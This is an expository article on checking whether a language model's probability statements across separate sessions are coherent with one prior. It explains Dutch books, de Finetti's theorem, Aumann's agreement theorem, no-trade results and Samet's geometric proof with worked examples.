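# Testing by bets whether a language model's probabilities come from one prior

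## What does it mean for stated probabilities to come from one prior?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a probability for almost any event, such as rain tomorrow, a recession next year, or a fall in a share price. It usually gives these probabilities in separate conversations with different users, so nothing guarantees that they are consistent with one another. They are consistent if a single probability distribution over everything that might happen, called a *prior*, could have produced all of them when combined with what the model saw in each conversation.

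Economists have shown that, in finite settings, the beliefs of several people with different information all derive from one prior if and only if no bet exists that every one of them always expects to win. A related theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) explains why two people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". The same criterion can test a single model if separate conversations take the place of separate people.

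Suppose someone asks a model in three new sessions how likely a certain stock is to fall tomorrow, and gets 0.40, 0.45 and 0.62. Whether anything is wrong depends on each session's *context*, which is everything the model receives before it states a probability, including evidence, wording, format, any role the user assigns and any earlier conversation.

If the three contexts were identical, the spread is noise, since models pick their words partly at random. Noise may account for little of the spread, though. The economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, put each of their questions about stock returns to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B five times, always in a new session, and 95 percent of the answers were the same all five times. If the third context had an extra line, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", which Andrews and Sarkar inserted in their tests,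 a jump to 0.62 would be a fault, because a phone battery carries no information about a stock. If the extra line were a headline about the company, a good forecaster might make such a jump too. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests holding the model's role fixed during a test, because it isn't clear that its answers as a weather forecaster and as some other character should agree.

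So differing numbers are a fault when no single prior could yield them all, given what each context reveals.

### States, priors and conditioning

*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an abstract example with five states, which can be pictured as a footrace with five numbered runners and one winner. A *state* is one complete way things could be, detailed enough to settle every question in the test. Here it is the number of the winner. An *event* is a set of states. For example, "an odd-numbered runner wins" is the set of states 1, 3 and 5. A *prior* gives each state a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. If every runner gets 1/5, the odd-numbered event has probability 3/5.

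A forecaster takes in evidence by *conditioning*, which means removing the states that the evidence excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they again add up to 1. In symbols, P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Suppose runners 1, 2 and 3 wear red and runners 4 and 5 wear blue. A forecaster who starts with a probability of 3/5 that an odd-numbered runner wins moves to (2/5) / (3/5) = 2/3 after learning that the winner wore red, or to (1/5) / (2/5) = 1/2 after learning that the winner wore blue. The two answers differ, but both are correct under the same prior. "Red" and "blue" form a *context family*, a set of mutually exclusive contexts that together cover all cases.

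A tester has to infer the prior from the answers, but different priors can give the same answers. For example, a prior that gives runners 1, 2 and 3 a chance of 1/6 each and runners 4 and 5 a chance of 1/4 each leads to the same answers as the uniform prior. Conditional on red, the three red runners get 1/3 each, and conditional on blue, the two blue runners get 1/2 each. Hellman and Pintér conclude that the later probabilities are what count for behaviour, and that the sensible question is whether some prior could have led to them.

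"Coming from one prior" means that at least one prior fits the answers, whether or not the model stores such a prior anywhere. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) similarly defines the ideal answers to all prompts by a single probability measure over states of the world, and treats whether a model's actual answers fit any such measure as an empirical question.

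### Probabilities as prices

Betting helps because checking every possible prior by hand would be hopeless. Someone who gives an event probability *p* should regard *p* as the fair price of a claim that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. A buyer at that price gains 1 − *p* with probability *p* and loses *p* with probability 1 − *p*, which averages out to zero. In Hajek's example, a person who gives heads a probability of 1/2 values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. Treating a probability as a fair price assumes that the person would sell at that price as readily as buy, so a bettor may take either side and scale the stakes up or down.

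Prediction markets sell claims of this kind, and people routinely read the market prices as probabilities. A betting test of a language model instead treats the model's probabilities as prices. The bets are hypothetical and are used to find contradictions, and the "profit" measures how bad a contradiction is.

Now let a model give 0.6 to an event in one session and 0.5 to its complement (the event's not occurring) in another, with the same evidence in both. At those prices a bettor can sell the model both claims and collect 1.1. Exactly one of the claims will pay out, and it will pay 1. The model's side of the deal looks like this:

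| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on the event, bought at 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Claim on the complement, bought at 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Each bet is fair by the model's own probability, but together the bets lose the model 0.1 in every state. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. If the two prices had added up to less than 1, the bettor would have bought both claims from the model instead of selling them.

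The philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in passing that someone could make a Dutch book against anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* recounts. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the theorem, which *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) dates to 1931. The theorem is that, for a finite list of events, the stated probabilities are *coherent*, meaning consistent with at least one probability distribution over the states, if and only if no Dutch book exists against them.

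One direction of the proof assumes that the prices come from some prior. Every bet at those prices then has an average gain of zero under that prior, and so does every combination of bets. No combination can therefore lose in every state, because its average gain would be negative.

The other direction, that prices which come from no single prior always allow a Dutch book, has a geometric proof. The two prices in the example are the coordinates of a point in the plane. If the event is certain to occur, the right prices are (1, 0), and if it is certain not to, they are (0, 1). A prior is a weighted average of those two cases, so the coherent price pairs are exactly the points on the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.5) lies off that line. Whenever a point lies outside a set of weighted averages like this one, a straight boundary separates the point from the set, and the coefficients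 of that boundary are the stakes of a Dutch book. Here the boundary runs parallel to the line and has coefficients 1 and 1, so the stakes are one claim of each kind. The same argument works in more dimensions when there are more events, and a standard computation, a linear program, finds the most profitable stakes.

Financial economists call the same mathematics the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. Under this theorem, a market offers no riskless profit exactly when its prices behave like averages under some probability distribution. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats the two theorems as one result that can be read as being about either beliefs or prices.

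Real contradictions tend to be less obvious than 0.6 against 0.5. Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. None of these numbers looks odd alone, but the first two events together make up the third, and their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each narrow claim and sells a third of a unit of the wide one gains about 0.011 whatever the return is.

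The theorem is attractive as a test because it is an "if and only if" statement. A tester could write separate checks for complements, sums, and events that imply other events, and still miss a contradiction. As Andrews points out, when no Dutch book exists, no further test of the same answers can show that the model is incoherent. But this guarantee covers only the events in the test. A single probability between 0 and 1 is always coherent, and adding events can expose a contradiction but never remove one.

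### Coherent, calibrated, accurate

Probabilities can be coherent even when the prior behind them is absurd. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 percent. This forecaster prices every event at 1 if it fits this prediction and at 0 if it doesn't, and no Dutch book exists against those prices.

*Calibration* is a different property, which researchers measure more often in language models. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70 percent of the events it gives a probability of 70 percent occur, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated model can still be incoherent. For example, suppose a model is asked whether each of three candidates will win an election, and whether each will lose. Exactly three of the six answers will be yes whoever wins, so a model that replies 0.5 to every question is perfectly calibrated on this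 set. But it has given three mutually exclusive victories a total probability of 1.5.

Matta and colleagues similarly object that a model can be perfectly calibrated without helping a user tell good answers from bad ones, if it gives its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer. They add that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the model. If the set includes only questions the model got wrong, any positive confidence is overconfidence.

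Coherence is related to accuracy in one way, because correcting incoherent probabilities can guarantee a smaller error whatever happens. Shifting the earlier pair, 0.6 and 0.5, to the coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error, a common penalty for forecasts, from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event occurs and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. The improvement is tiny, and the corrected pair may still be far from the truth.

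Measuring calibration or accuracy requires outcomes, but checking coherence requires only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events. The tester knows those relations by construction, so the test can run on the day the model answers. Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of a stock's return on a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead. They could calculate the guaranteed profit immediately, and it averaged 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 per unit of total stake. The test also works for forecasts of past events whose outcomes the model may have seen during training. Memorised outcomes would make the model look misleadingly accurate, but its answers would still have to be coherent to pass.

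### When the contexts carry different evidence

De Finetti's theorem covers prices that rest on one body of information. Applying it across contexts with different evidence can make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. In the footrace, the forecaster with the uniform prior priced a bet on an odd-numbered winner at 2/3 after learning that the winner wore red, and at 1/2 after learning that the winner wore blue. Pooling these prices produces an apparent Dutch book, in which a bettor buys at 1/2, sells at 2/3 and keeps 1/6. No bettor could have made both trades, because the winner wore only one colour.

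Contexts from different families can hold at the same time, which makes the trap harder to see. Suppose runners 1 and 2 belong to a northern club and runners 3, 4 and 5 to a southern one, and a second set of sessions reveals the winner's club instead of the shirt. If runner 1 wins, the "red" session gives a probability of 2/3 for an odd-numbered winner and the "north" session gives 1/2, both from the uniform prior. A bettor who sees both sessions can buy the bet at the "north" price and sell it at the "red" price. If runner 4 wins, the "blue" session gives 1/2 and the "south" session gives 2/3, so the bettor must instead buy at the shirt session's price and sell at the club session's. The bettor profits from knowing both shirt and club, while each session reveals only one of them. In a fair test, each bet can depend only on information in the context that produced the probability being bet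 against.

Testing one context at a time is no better, because it misses answers that can't all come from one prior. Suppose the colour sessions are as before, with equal chances for runners 1, 2 and 3 after "red" and for runners 4 and 5 after "blue". The "south" session gives its three runners equal chances, but the "north" session gives runner 1 a chance of 2/3 and runner 2 a chance of 1/3. The probabilities in each of the four contexts add up to 1, so each context is coherent by de Finetti's theorem. Yet no single prior fits all four. The "red" answers require runners 1, 2 and 3 to be equally likely, while the "north" answers require runner 1 to be twice as likely as runner 2. Both can hold only if all three runners have probability zero. The "south" answers make runners 4 and 5 as likely as runner 3, so all five runners would have probability zero, but a prior's probabilities must add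 up to 1.

Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, shows that a prior fits one person's beliefs if it is a weighted average of the beliefs that person might come to hold. A common prior exists if a single prior fits everyone's beliefs. In the footrace, each context family plays the part of one person. Many priors fit the colour sessions and many fit the club sessions, but none fits both. Detecting this by betting requires a theorem about people who know different things. For instance, Chen, Lehrer and colleagues (2015), in *Agreeing to agree and Dutch books*, study an outsider who makes contracts with several differently informed people and profits in every state.

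## Why does a shared prior rule out agreeing to disagree?

Suppose that in the footrace Ann sees the winner's shirt and Ben hears the winner's club, and both start from the uniform prior. If runner 1 wins, Ann says 2/3 for an odd-numbered winner and Ben says 1/2, as in the two kinds of session, but they agree once they tell each other their numbers. Ann would have said 1/2 after seeing blue, so Ben can infer from her 2/3 that the shirt was red. Ann can likewise infer from Ben's 1/2 that the club was the northern one. Both now know that the winner is runner 1 or runner 2, so both say 1/2.

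Aumann's theorem applies once neither person can learn anything more from the other's probability. To state it, we have to specify exactly what each person knows, including what each knows about the other.

### Partitions and common knowledge

An *information partition* divides the states into non-overlapping cells that together cover every state. The person learns only which cell contains the true state. Ann's partition is {1,2,3} and {4,5}, and Ben's is {1,2} and {3,4,5}. A person *knows* an event if it occurs in every state of their cell. When runner 1 wins, Ann knows that the winner wore red, but she doesn't know that they came from the north, because her cell also contains runner 3.

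Likewise, Ben knows that Ann knows something if it holds throughout every cell of Ann's that overlaps his. Each further "knows that" adds a step from one person's cell to any overlapping cell of the other's. *Common knowledge* is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. An event is therefore common knowledge if it holds in every state reachable from the true one in any number of these steps. In the race, Ann's red cell connects runner 1 to runner 3, and Ben's southern cell connects runner 3 to runners 4 and 5. All five states are reachable, so Ann and Ben have common knowledge only of what is true whoever wins.

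The proof uses only the fact that the reachable states can always be divided into whole cells of Ann's and also into whole cells of Ben's.

### The theorem and its proof

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that one gives an event A the probability *q*₁ and the other gives it *q*₂, then *q*₁ = *q*₂.

Let R be the set of reachable states. Because Ann's number is common knowledge, she would give A probability *q*₁ in each of her cells inside R. For each such cell C, conditioning means that P(A and C) = *q*₁ × P(C). Adding these equations over all her cells in R gives P(A and R) = *q*₁ × P(R), so *q*₁ is the probability of A given R. Ben's cells also fill R, so the same addition shows that *q*₂ is the probability of A given R. Ann and Ben share one prior, which has only one value for that probability, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

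The same argument applies to a school. If every class is 60 percent girls, the school is 60 percent girls, so sorting the same pupils into sports teams can't produce teams that are all 50 percent girls.

Aumann wrote that the result is "mathematically trivial" once the framework is in place. The result depends mostly on that framework, especially the requirement of common knowledge, which is much stronger than it first appears.

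### Knowing the other person's number is not enough

Take nine equally likely states and the event {3,4}. Ann and Ben now have these partitions:

| Person | Cell | Probability of {3,4} |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | {1,2,3} | 1/3 |
| Ann | {4,5,6} | 1/3 |
| Ann | {7,8,9} | 0 |
| Ben | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 |
| Ben | {5,6,7,8} | 0 |
| Ben | {9} | 0 |

Suppose the true state is 1, so Ann says 1/3 and Ben says 1/2. Ann knows Ben's number, because all three states she considers possible lie in his first cell. Ben knows Ann's number too, because she would say 1/3 in any of states 1 to 4. They therefore disagree even though they share a prior and know each other's numbers.

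At the next level, however, Ben doesn't know that Ann knows his number, because he can't rule out state 4. In that state Ann would be in the cell {4,5,6} and would think that Ben might be saying 0. All nine states are reachable from state 1, and neither person's number is constant across them. Weighted by the probabilities of the cells, though, both people's numbers average 2/9, the prior probability of the event.

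With longer chains of overlapping cells, the two people's knowledge of each other's numbers fails at a higher level. Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World*, point out that two people can know each other's numbers, know that they know them, and so on up to some high finite level, and still have different numbers.

Announcing the numbers aloud tells each person the other's view and also makes the announcement itself common knowledge. Suppose Ann and Ben announce at the same moment, in rounds. In the first round Ann says 1/3 and Ben says 1/2, and Ben's 1/2 publicly rules out states 5 to 9. In the second round both repeat their numbers. Ann's repeated answer is still informative, because in state 4 she would now have known the state and said 1. Her second 1/3 therefore rules out state 4, and in the third round Ben says 1/3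 as well.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that in finite settings an exchange like this always ends in agreement. They also found cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting numbers round after round and agree only at the last step.

Reaching agreement can take several rounds partly because a probability is a poor summary of the evidence behind it. In Aumann's illustration, two people who think every bias of a coin equally likely each watch some tosses and then give a probability that the next toss will be heads. A person who has seen one head says 2/3, and so does a person who has seen three heads and a tail. If neither knows how many tosses the other has watched, neither can tell from the other's probability how much weight to give it.

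Two people can agree without having pooled everything they know. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, describe two firms that each know only whether they themselves are profitable. If all four combinations are equally likely, each firm gives probability 1/2 to the event that both are in the same position, whether or not it is profitable itself. These probabilities are equal and common knowledge, yet the firms could settle the question by comparing accounts. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. For almost all priors, exchanging probabilities once leads people to the probability they would have reached by pooling their evidence.

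### How a bet unravels

In state 1 of the nine-state example, suppose Ann and Ben can trade a claim that pays 1 if the state is 3 or 4, at a price of 0.4. Ben wants to buy because he thinks the claim is worth 0.5, and Ann wants to sell because she thinks it is worth 1/3. If each relies only on their own estimate, they trade.

Now suppose each considers when the other would accept. Ben would buy only in states 1 to 4, since he gives the event probability 0 everywhere else. In the cell {1,2,3}, Ann learns nothing from his acceptance and still wants to sell. In the cell {4,5,6}, she would learn from his acceptance that the state was 4 and that she would have to pay out 1 on a claim sold for 0.4, so she would refuse. Ben can work out that Ann will sell to him only in states 1 to 3, where the claim is worth 1/3 on average, so he won't pay 0.4 for it. The possibility of state 4 prevents the trade,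 even though Ann knows that the state is not 4.

By this reasoning, both sides will still want to bet only if neither learns anything from the other's acceptance. This is the case when their disagreement is common knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann gives an event probability 0.7 and Ben gives it 0.5. At a price of 0.6 for a claim that pays 1 if the event happens, Ann expects to gain 0.1 by buying and Ben expects to gain 0.1 by selling. Neither learns anything from the other's willingness, and any price strictly between 0.5 and 0.7 would also attract both. Aumann's theorem implies that people with a common prior can never be in this position.

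### What the no-trade theorems assume about risk

Whether people accept a bet depends on their attitude to risk as well as their probabilities. A farmer and a miller with identical beliefs may both gain from fixing the price of grain in advance, because this protects the farmer if the price falls and the miller if it rises. To conclude anything about priors from a trade, we have to rule out this motive.

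In 1983, James Sebenius and John Geanakoplos considered two people who are risk-neutral, meaning they judge a bet only by its average payment. According to Brandenburger and colleagues' summary, the result was that two such people who start from a common prior cannot agree to bet with each other.

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) allows traders to dislike risk. It assumes instead that, before any private information arrives, they have already reached a position that no further trade could improve for one of them without harming another. All useful insurance is therefore in place. Each trader then receives private information, such as a report on the crop. If it becomes common knowledge that a trade is feasible and would not lower any trader's expected utility, then every trader is indifferent to it. If they all strictly dislike risk, no trade takes place.

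The proof resembles Aumann's. Suppose that throughout some commonly known set of states, everyone welcomed a trade and at least one trader strictly gained. Then the traders could have agreed in advance to make that trade in those states and do nothing otherwise. Averaged over all states, this plan would have helped someone and hurt nobody, which contradicts the assumption that the starting position could not be improved.

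Milgrom and Stokey's example shows why strict risk aversion matters. Two people receive different signals, and each thinks their side of an even-money bet wins with probability 2/3. Reasoning inward from the most extreme signals, as in the nine-state case, they find that both would accept at only one signal in the middle, where the odds are exactly even. Risk-neutral people wouldn't mind taking the bet there, but anyone even slightly risk-averse would decline.

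Their theorem doesn't require a fully common prior. Traders may start with different probabilities for a good harvest, as long as they agree on how likely each possible report would be given a good harvest and given a bad one. After the first round of trade, they have nothing more to gain from their differences about the harvest. The risk-neutral version is therefore more useful for detecting a common prior. It assumes people share the whole prior, and appetite for risk can't explain a bet that both sides expect to win.

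### From events to payoffs

Someone who looks only at the probabilities of events can miss a disagreement. One set of footrace answers fits no single prior. Ann, who sees the shirt, treats the runners in each colour as equally likely. Ben, who hears the club, treats the southern runners as equally likely, but after "north" he gives runners 1 and 2 chances of 2/3 and 1/3. Yet there is no event on which they commonly know that they disagree. Ann's probabilities are multiples of 1/3 after red and multiples of 1/2 after blue, so the only probabilities she can give an event after both colours are 0 and 1.

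The disagreement shows up when they consider a *payoff*, which assigns an amount of money to every state. Consider one in which Ben pays Ann these amounts, with a minus sign where Ann pays Ben:

| Winner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben pays Ann | −5 | +9 | −3 | +1 | +1 |

After red, Ann expects to receive (−5 + 9 − 3)/3 = 1/3, and after blue she expects 1. Ben expects her to receive (2/3)(−5) + (1/3)(9) = −1/3 after "north" and (−3 + 1 + 1)/3 = −1/3 after "south", so he expects to gain 1/3 in either case. This is therefore an *agreeable bet*, meaning that its payments sum to zero and every party expects to gain whatever that party learns.

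For two people, an agreeable bet is the same thing as a commonly known disagreement about the sign of a payoff's expected value. If Ann receives the payoff, Ben receives its negative. Ann expects to win when she gives the payoff a positive expected value, and Ben expects to win when he gives it a negative one. If both hold in every cell, both are common knowledge. (If they hold only throughout some smaller commonly known set, the two people can bet on that set alone.)

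By the averaging proof, no agreeable bet can exist under a common prior. The payoff's average under the prior would have to be positive, because its expected value is positive in all of Ann's cells, and also negative, because its expected value is negative in all of Ben's. An agreeable bet therefore proves that there is no common prior. In finite settings the converse also holds, so if there is no common prior, an agreeable bet exists.

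If each person's exact expected value for a payoff is common knowledge, those values must also be equal, by the same argument. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman, 2007) extends this result to people whose priors differ. The difference between their commonly known expected values equals the difference between the payoff's averages under a particular pair of priors, one for each person. As the two priors approach each other, the possible difference between the commonly known values shrinks to zero.

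### Can people with a common prior disagree after all?

Scientists who have debated a question for decades presumably know one another's opinions, yet many still disagree. Aumann saw that this might be evidence against the idea, which he credited to John Harsanyi, that all differences in probability come from differences in information. He didn't think the evidence was conclusive, because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

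The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that such scientists might even have the same prior. Besides a shared prior, the theorem's proof assumes that the people have common knowledge of which prior they share, that they both condition on it, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that nobody's evidence is false. Lederman weakens each of these assumptions in turn and constructs a commonly known disagreement each time.

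One of these cases has six equally likely states and the event {1,6}. Arnheim's cells are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and he gives the event probability 1/3 in both. Diotima's cells are {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. She correctly says 1/2 in the first, but in the second she conditions incorrectly and says 1/2 instead of 1/4. Since neither person's number ever varies, both numbers are common knowledge. If the true state is 1, Arnheim and Diotima have both conditioned correctly from the same prior, and they openly disagree only because Diotima would have made a mistake in her other cell. If she conditioned correctly in both cells, Arnheim could infer from her 1/2 that the state was 1 or 2, and he would move to 1/2 himself.

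This is a good objection to the slogan that people with common priors can't agree to disagree, but it doesn't refute the theorem, whose premise covers every cell, including those that don't contain the true state. Diotima's answer in {3,4,5,6} doesn't follow from the shared prior. No other prior fits all the answers, because trading a claim on {1,6} at 0.4 gives both people an expected gain in every state. Lederman's sense of "common prior" seems right for deciding whether two scientists are being irrational today. But a test of whether everything two people would say comes from one prior should detect Diotima's hypothetical mistake.

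In another of Lederman's cases, it is common knowledge that Leo and Ulrich share a prior, but which prior they share varies from state to state. Lederman argues that this could happen to rational people, who might be unsure which prior is right if that depended on unknown physical laws. Ulrich can't tell states 3 to 7 apart, and the shared prior changes between states 4 and 5. If his probabilities stayed the same across states 3 to 7, the prior from the first four states would account for both men's beliefs everywhere, and Aumann's theorem would rule out the disagreement. So Ulrich must hold different probabilities in states where his information is identical, which means he doesn't have one prior in the sense of a single distribution that fixes his probabilities once his information is given.

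Lederman's other two assumptions concern the information itself, and only some failures of them matter. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021) models people who, for example, fail to notice when nothing happens. In one example, the states *a*, *b* and *c* have probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. In *b* the person knows the state. In *a* the person thinks it could be *a* or *b*, and in *c* that it could be *b* or *c*, without realizing that being uncertain rules out *b*. Offered a bet that wins 1 in *b* and loses 1 otherwise, this person expects to win 1 in *b* and 1/5 in each of the other states. But the bet's average under the prior is −1/7, so an opponent with the same prior and no information would take the other side. The person in effect counts *b* three times, because it is among the possibilities in every state.

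Yet these two people can't agree to disagree about the probability of an event. If the first person gave an event the same probability *q* in all three states, we could add the equations for {*a*,*b*} and {*b*,*c*}, subtract the one for {*b*}, and find that the event's prior probability was also *q*. The same subtraction isn't valid for inequalities, so it can't rule out the bet. Geanakoplos proves that, in general, people must make more serious errors to agree to disagree about a probability than to knowingly bet against each other.

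## Does the absence of an agreeable bet prove a shared prior?

With finitely many people and states, a common prior exists if and only if no agreeable bet does. The averaging proof shows only that a common prior rules out such bets. The converse, that some prior must account for everyone's beliefs if no such bet exists, is harder to prove.

The condition is stronger than it sounds because it covers every way of assigning payments to states, including bets nobody would think to offer.

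### Four answers that fit no prior

Suppose a box comes from warehouse A or B and contains product X or Y, so that there are four states: AX, AY, BY and BX. Ann reads the label and learns the warehouse. Ben opens the box and learns the product. They give these probabilities:

| Person | Learns | States |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | P(X given A) = 2/3 |
| Ann | B | P(Y given B) = 1/2 |
| Ben | Y | P(A given Y) = 1/2 |
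| Ben | X | P(B given X) = 1/2 |

No answer looks wrong alone. The conflict appears in the odds, meaning the probability of one possibility divided by the probability of the other. Under any prior P, the odds of X against Y are P(AX)/P(AY) given A and P(BX)/P(BY) given B. Dividing the odds given A by the odds given B yields

P(AX) × P(BY) / (P(AY) × P(BX)).

Ben's answers determine the same quantity, because it also equals the odds of A against B given X, divided by those odds given Y. Ann's answers make it 2 and Ben's make it 1, so no prior fits both. Giving some state probability zero doesn't help, because each answer would then force a neighbouring state to zero, until every state had probability zero.

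By the theorem, an agreeable bet must exist. We can find one by going through the four states in turn and giving each person slightly more than they need to accept. Suppose Ben pays Ann 1 in state AX. After seeing X, Ben thinks AX and BX equally likely, so he must receive more than 1 in BX, say 1.25. After reading B, Ann needs more than 1.25 in BY to want the bet, say 1.5. After seeing Y, Ben needs more than 1.5 in AY, say 1.75. After reading A, Ann wins 1 with probability 2/3 and loses 1.75 with probability 1/3, so she still expects to gain, as she would with any loss below 2.

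| | AX | AY | BY | BX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben pays Ann | 1 | −1.75 | 1.5 | −1.25 |

Ann expects to gain 1/12 after A and 1/8 after B. Ben expects to gain 1/8 whichever product he sees.

If Ann had given X a probability of 1/2 after reading A, she would have accepted only a loss below 1 in AY, but Ben would have demanded more than 1 there. Hellman and Pintér use a circular chain of inequalities like this one to show that no agreeable bet exists when all four answers are 1/2, as they are under the uniform prior.

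As in the footrace, Aumann's theorem can't reveal the fault in the original answers. Ann gives the same probability after both labels only to the impossible event and the certain event, and she and Ben agree about those.

### The bet is a plane between two sets of priors

Samet proves the theorem with geometry. Each person's possible priors are the weighted averages of the beliefs that the person might come to hold. With the states in the order AX, AY, BY, BX, Ann's two possible beliefs are (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2). The weights are her prior probabilities of A and B, which her answers don't determine, so her possible priors form the line segment between those two points. Ben's form the segment from (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) to (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0).

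Probability distributions over four states fill a tetrahedron in which each corner stands for certainty about one state. Ann's segment starts a third of the way along the edge from AX to AY and ends at the midpoint of the opposite edge. Ben's segment joins the midpoints of two other opposite edges. Because Ann's answer after A is 2/3, the segments do not touch, and a plane fits between them. If her answer were 1/2, her segment would also join two midpoints, and it would cross Ben's at the centre of the tetrahedron, which is the uniform prior.

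Such a plane always exists when two closed, bounded, convex sets don't meet. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) One such plane lies halfway between the closest pair of points, one from each set, at right angles to the line joining them. Because the sets are convex, a set that reached this plane would also contain a point closer to the other set than its point in that pair.

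The plane's equation has one coefficient for each state, and we can turn these coefficients into the payments of a bet. If we multiply each probability in a prior by the coefficient for that state and add up, the total is above some number *c* for all of Ann's priors and below *c* for all of Ben's. We then subtract *c* from every coefficient. Because the probabilities in a prior add up to 1, this lowers every total by *c*, so Ann's totals are now positive and Ben's negative. The new coefficients are the payments from Ben to Ann, and each total is the average payment under that prior. Each belief that Ann might come to hold is itself one of her possible priors, the one that gives all the weight to that cell. She therefore expects to gain whatever she learns, and so does Ben, who takes the other side of the bet.

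With three or more people, it isn't enough to check them in pairs. Suppose a race has three runners. Cara learns only whether runner 3 won, and if not, she thinks runner 1 twice as likely to have won as runner 2. Dan learns only whether runner 1 won, and otherwise thinks runners 2 and 3 equally likely. Eve learns only whether runner 2 won, and otherwise thinks runners 1 and 3 equally likely. Each pair has a common prior. For example, Cara and Dan can share (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and Dan and Eve can share the uniform prior. But no prior fits all three, and a three-way bet exploits this:

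| Winner | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara receives | 10 | −15 | 1 |
| Dan receives | 1 | 14 | −13 |
| Eve receives | −11 | 1 | 12 |

Each column adds up to zero, and each person expects to gain at least 1/2 whatever they learn. The priors now fill a triangle, and each person's priors form a line from a corner to the opposite side. Any two of these lines cross, but all three rarely meet at one point.

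Samet handles any number of people by using a larger space in which each point is a list of priors, one for each person. The lists that fit everyone's answers form a convex set, and so do the lists whose entries are all identical. A common prior exists exactly when these two sets overlap. If they don't, a plane separating them defines a payoff for each person. The expected payoffs add up to more than zero, but the actual payoffs add up to less than zero in every state. Distributing the shortfall among the people brings the total to zero in every state. Fixed transfers between them then spread the expected gain so that everyone expects to win in every cell.

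The geometric argument constructs a bet when there is no prior. An earlier proof by the economist Stephen Morris works in the opposite direction, using the absence of a bet to construct a prior. Morris (2020) explains in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* that the proof uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. By this lemma, if a list of inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable weights and adding them up produces a contradiction. Here the inequalities describe a bet in which the payments in each state add up to no more than zero and nobody in any cell expects a loss. If no such bet gives anyone an expected gain, the lemma supplies a weight for each state and each cell. The weights on the states, rescaled to add up to 1, are the common prior.

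### An outsider's profit

Lehrer and Samet (2014), in *Belief consistency and trade consistency*, show that an agreeable bet and a Dutch book can each be turned into the other. An agreeable bet is therefore no less damning, even though Ann and Ben only pass money to each other and no outsider takes it from them.

Suppose an outsider arranges the bet on the box and charges each person half of their expected gain. Ann pays 1/24 after reading A or 1/16 after reading B, and Ben pays 1/16 in either case. Both still expect to gain, so both accept. The bet's payments between Ann and Ben cancel out, and the outsider keeps the fees: 5/48 if the box came from A and 1/8 if it came from B. The outsider profits in every state, so this is a Dutch book against Ann and Ben as a group. It is fair in the sense that each person's fee depends only on what that person knows.

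Conversely, an outsider's Dutch book against a group becomes an agreeable bet if the outsider returns the profit in equal shares. The payments within the group then add up to zero, and everyone expects to gain even more than before.

Ann and Ben are each coherent alone, but together they lose money in every state, even though one of them always comes out ahead. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, had already distinguished individual from joint incoherence in game theory. They imagine an observer who bets against all the players at once. A player who chooses one strategy over another shows that they would swap the other strategy's payoffs for those of the chosen one, and the observer can combine such swaps across players. An outcome of the game is *jointly coherent* if no combination lets the observer take money from the group at that outcome without risking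 a loss at any other.

Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player receives a private recommendation drawn from a single distribution, and nobody can gain by ignoring it. Aumann had derived correlated equilibrium by assuming a common prior. Nau and McCardle instead assume that the group never exposes itself to a sure loss, and they prove that the players then behave as if they shared a prior. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* applies the same approach to games with private information, and so reconciles the common prior with the view that probabilities are personal. Critics had thought the two were incompatible.

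### Who proved the theorem

Morris proved the theorem in a 1991 doctoral thesis, apparently without knowing Nau and McCardle's paper, but credits them with an argument that implicitly contains the equivalence. Morris thought the result straightforward and was more interested in its extensions. In the version published in 1994, it is part (iv) of a lemma in the appendix.

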